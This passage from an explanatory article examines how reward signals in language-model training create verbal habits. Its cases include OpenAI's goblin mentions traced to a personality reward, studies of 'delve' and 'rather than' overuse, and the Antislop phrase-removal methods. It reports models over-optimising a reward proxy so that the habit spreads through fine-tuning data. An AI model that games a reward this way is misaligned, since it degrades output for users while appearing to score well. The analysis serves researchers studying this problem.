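| Criteria added one by one, scored | 55.7% | 13.4% |
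| Criteria added one by one, compared in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

People also preferred the full method's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Three annotators judged 500 pairs each and agreed only moderately, which is normal for fiction. They didn't compare the full method with ordinary rubric training, so the evidence that it works better than rubric training comes from language models.

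Comparing responses in pairs made a large difference for stories but only a small one for health advice. The researchers attribute this to the health criteria being easier to verify. A judge can check whether a reply lists the side effects of each treatment it suggests, and a score for that means much the same from one reply to the next. Emotional resonance in a story is harder to rate on a fixed scale, so the judge's answer is more useful when it only has to pick which of two stories has more.

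## Word habits observed in deployed chatbots

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the reward and could measure how the text changed. With a commercial chatbot, outsiders usually see only the text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a partial exception, because it traces one of ChatGPT's odder verbal habits to a reward.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time. A rise of 175% can be small in absolute terms. For example, if one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin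 before, fewer than three in 10,000 would afterwards. OpenAI's text doesn't give the actual rates.

Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that they were concentrated in replies from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with hidden instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Its replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions to be playful explain part of the difference.

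To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs that its models had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

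OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. One simple explanation is that the model uses the same weights in both cases. An update that adds a fixed amount to the model's internal score for "goblin" multiplies the probability of a rare word by about the same factor in every context. A factor of three turns 3 mentions per 1,000 replies into 9, and 1 per 10,000 into 3.

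Reusing model outputs could then carry the habit into later models. Developers often use replies that a model wrote during reward training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given replies. If the rewarded replies contain extra mentions of goblins, so will the examples, and the next model will start out mentioning goblins more often. A KL penalty may not help at that point, because developers commonly use the fine-tuned model as the reference model, which would already have the same habit.

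OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality.

### How far the reward resembled a keyword rule

Nobody at OpenAI had written a rule that added points for "goblin". The company doesn't describe how the Nerdy reward worked, but it had an effect similar to a small presence reward. Under the formula for the best policy, an advantage of only 0.10 points at β = 0.1 would multiply a rare word's frequency by about 2.75, a rise of 175%. OpenAI hasn't published its values, so this only illustrates how little reward such a rise needs.

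The audit doesn't show that the word itself caused the higher scores. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A direct test would replace "goblin" with a plainer noun and score the reply again, much as the controlled audits of reward models changed one feature of style at a time. OpenAI reports no such test. The word could have become more common even if it only accompanied the playfulness being rewarded. "Oil" apparently became more common in this way when researchers rewarded GPT-2 for writing "Canada".

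OpenAI was reporting on its own system, and outsiders can't rerun the audit. The report doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with creature words ahead in 16. If each dataset were a coin toss, creature words would lead in at least 16 of 21 about once in 75 tries. With several hundred datasets, chance could be effectively ruled out. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblin mentions disappeared. Its explanation is still plausible, because the mentions were concentrated in Nerdy replies and the audit found a matching bias in the reward for that personality.

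Outside evidence for the habit is stronger than outside evidence for its cause. Just before OpenAI's account appeared, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported simple tests of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 replies when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G. The post presents these results as evidence against human feedback as the cause, but the habit showed up mainly in metaphors, which a request for an animal's name doesn't call for. The post also quotes the voting site LMArena, which had plotted goblin-like words in its own traffic for successive GPT models, with no instruction suppressing them.

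OpenAI's remedy also relied on words. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company instead gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users soon found the instruction.

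A plain word filter can't distinguish a verbal tic from a legitimate use of the same word. When OpenAI searched the data for other creatures, most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every text containing the word would mainly have removed good ones. "Pigeon" did count as a tic, but some people do ask about pigeons. OpenAI doesn't report how much legitimate text its filter removed.

### Did human feedback teach chatbots to write "delve"?

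Researchers studying older habits have not had access to the reward. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, lists 21 words that became much more common in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024. "Delves" went from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. ChatGPT appeared between those dates, so it is an obvious possible cause, but the counts don't show why a chatbot would prefer these words. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), the earlier paper found no evidence that the raw training data or the method of choosing tokens was responsible, and left open whether human feedback was.

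Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the opening halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of a small Llama model, which wrote continuations. The Base version was trained only to predict text. The Instruct version was trained further, including with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 in Instruct's, and "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

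This comparison is better than counting words in published papers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Instruct had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown that these cause overuse. The goblin case suggests that instruction tuning could, since supervised fine-tuning can pass on a word if a model that already overused it wrote some of the examples.

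The second step tested whether people like the words. Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers discarded any that contained one or more of the 21 notorious words, because readers may have turned against those. They scored each remaining version by adding a weight for every occurrence of a word that Instruct used more than Base, with larger weights for larger increases. The score is in effect a count reward with weights taken from data. They then selected 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths and large differences in score.

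The researchers recruited the 400 participants from the Global South, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often recruit raters there. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Those who remained picked the higher-scoring version in 52.4% of their 4,039 choices.

The 52.4% figure is weaker support than it first appears. Juzek and Ward's main significance test treats every choice as independent, although each participant could make twenty. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between items. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The very small p-value published with that analysis comes from a test of whether the rate differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

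"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the explanation badly. Participants chose the higher-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stuck out and put readers off, as "delve" does. Even if raters had preferred the version with "nuanced" 52.4% of the time, the formula for the best policy at β = 0.1 would raise the odds of that version over the other by a factor of only about 2.6, yet the word became more than eighty times as common. Either training amplified the preference much more than the formula predicts, or something else contributed.

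Similar habits occur outside English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a comparison by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb like "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. Preference data written mostly in English could produce this pattern, but so could text shared across languages in the original training data.

Frequency studies are also becoming harder to interpret because people are picking up chatbots' words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an abrupt rise in words such as "delve" and "meticulous" in unscripted podcast speech after ChatGPT's release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a brief chat with it. A recent text that contains "delve" may therefore be entirely human, and a model trained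 on recent human text may learn the word before it receives any feedback.

### Phrases that annoy only when they recur

A study of a much more ordinary phrase, "rather than", includes the test missing from the goblin audit. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase occurred 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. They also had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. The original papers used the phrase 0.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.08 times in GPT-4o's versions and 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol.

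The researchers then used four open reward models to score three versions of sentences from real papers: the original, one with the "rather than" clause deleted, and one with an ordinary clause of the same length in its place. They included the third version to control for a preference for longer text. They conclude that open reward models give higher scores to the construction, and that the raters behind public preference datasets also favour it.

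Yet rewarding "rather than" didn't always lead to a habit. Tülu 3, whose preference data was among the sets they examined, used the phrase no more often after preference training than before it. Its papers were short and most didn't contain the phrase, so a slight increase would have been hard to detect. Still, this is a reason not to assume that every preference found in a reward model will show up in the chatbot.

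Raters may reward a phrase that readers find annoying because the two groups see different amounts of it. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from. About one in ten of the uses from 2026 annoyed them, but almost none from 2019 did. They seldom agreed on which ones, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. Both expected this result, which may have made them more alert to the phrase in general.

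Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a single contrast makes one reply look careful, while the harm builds up over a whole text. OpenAI similarly remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A reward that scores each reply separately can't penalize a flourish for having appeared in the previous fifty replies.

### Taking the phrases out again

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built tools for finding and removing overused phrases. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each model and divided each word's frequency by its frequency in human text. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. Such ratios can be enormous when people rarely use a name, so they are a poor guide to how often readers see it. In some models' output, the construction "It's not X, it's Y" was only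 6.3 times as common as in human writing, though readers may well notice it more.

The crudest remedy is to ban the first token of each listed phrase. If the software splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", this also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

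new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At some point the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely. The sampler ignores candidates less than 10% as likely as the leader, so "Tapestry" is still chosen. This is similar to the exception in OpenAI's goblin instruction, except that the model's own probabilities replace a judgement of relevance. The ban would also fail to stop a habit so strong that it left no likely alternative.

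The sampler slowed text generation by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model to avoid the phrases, using pairs that differ in a single token. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), stops widening the gap once a preferred token's score exceeds the rejected token's by a set margin, and keeps the scores of unrelated tokens close to their original values. The table gives results for Gemma with a list of 8,000 phrases.

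| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality (out of 100) | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |

Banning first tokens reduced writing quality to 28. In a separate test of FTPO without the margin, the model dropped 98% of the listed phrases, but its writing quality fell to 19.6. This is another case of over-optimisation, with the absence of listed phrases as the proxy. GPT-5 judged the quality, and no people rated the stories.

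A model can also use one phrase less often while using similar phrases more often. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers on the 2019 titles in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while constructions of the form "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Nobody had told it to avoid either construction, and Zamaraeva and colleagues found that direct swaps within a sentence were uncommon. A developer who tracked only "rather than" would have recorded an improvement, even though the two constructions together had become more common.
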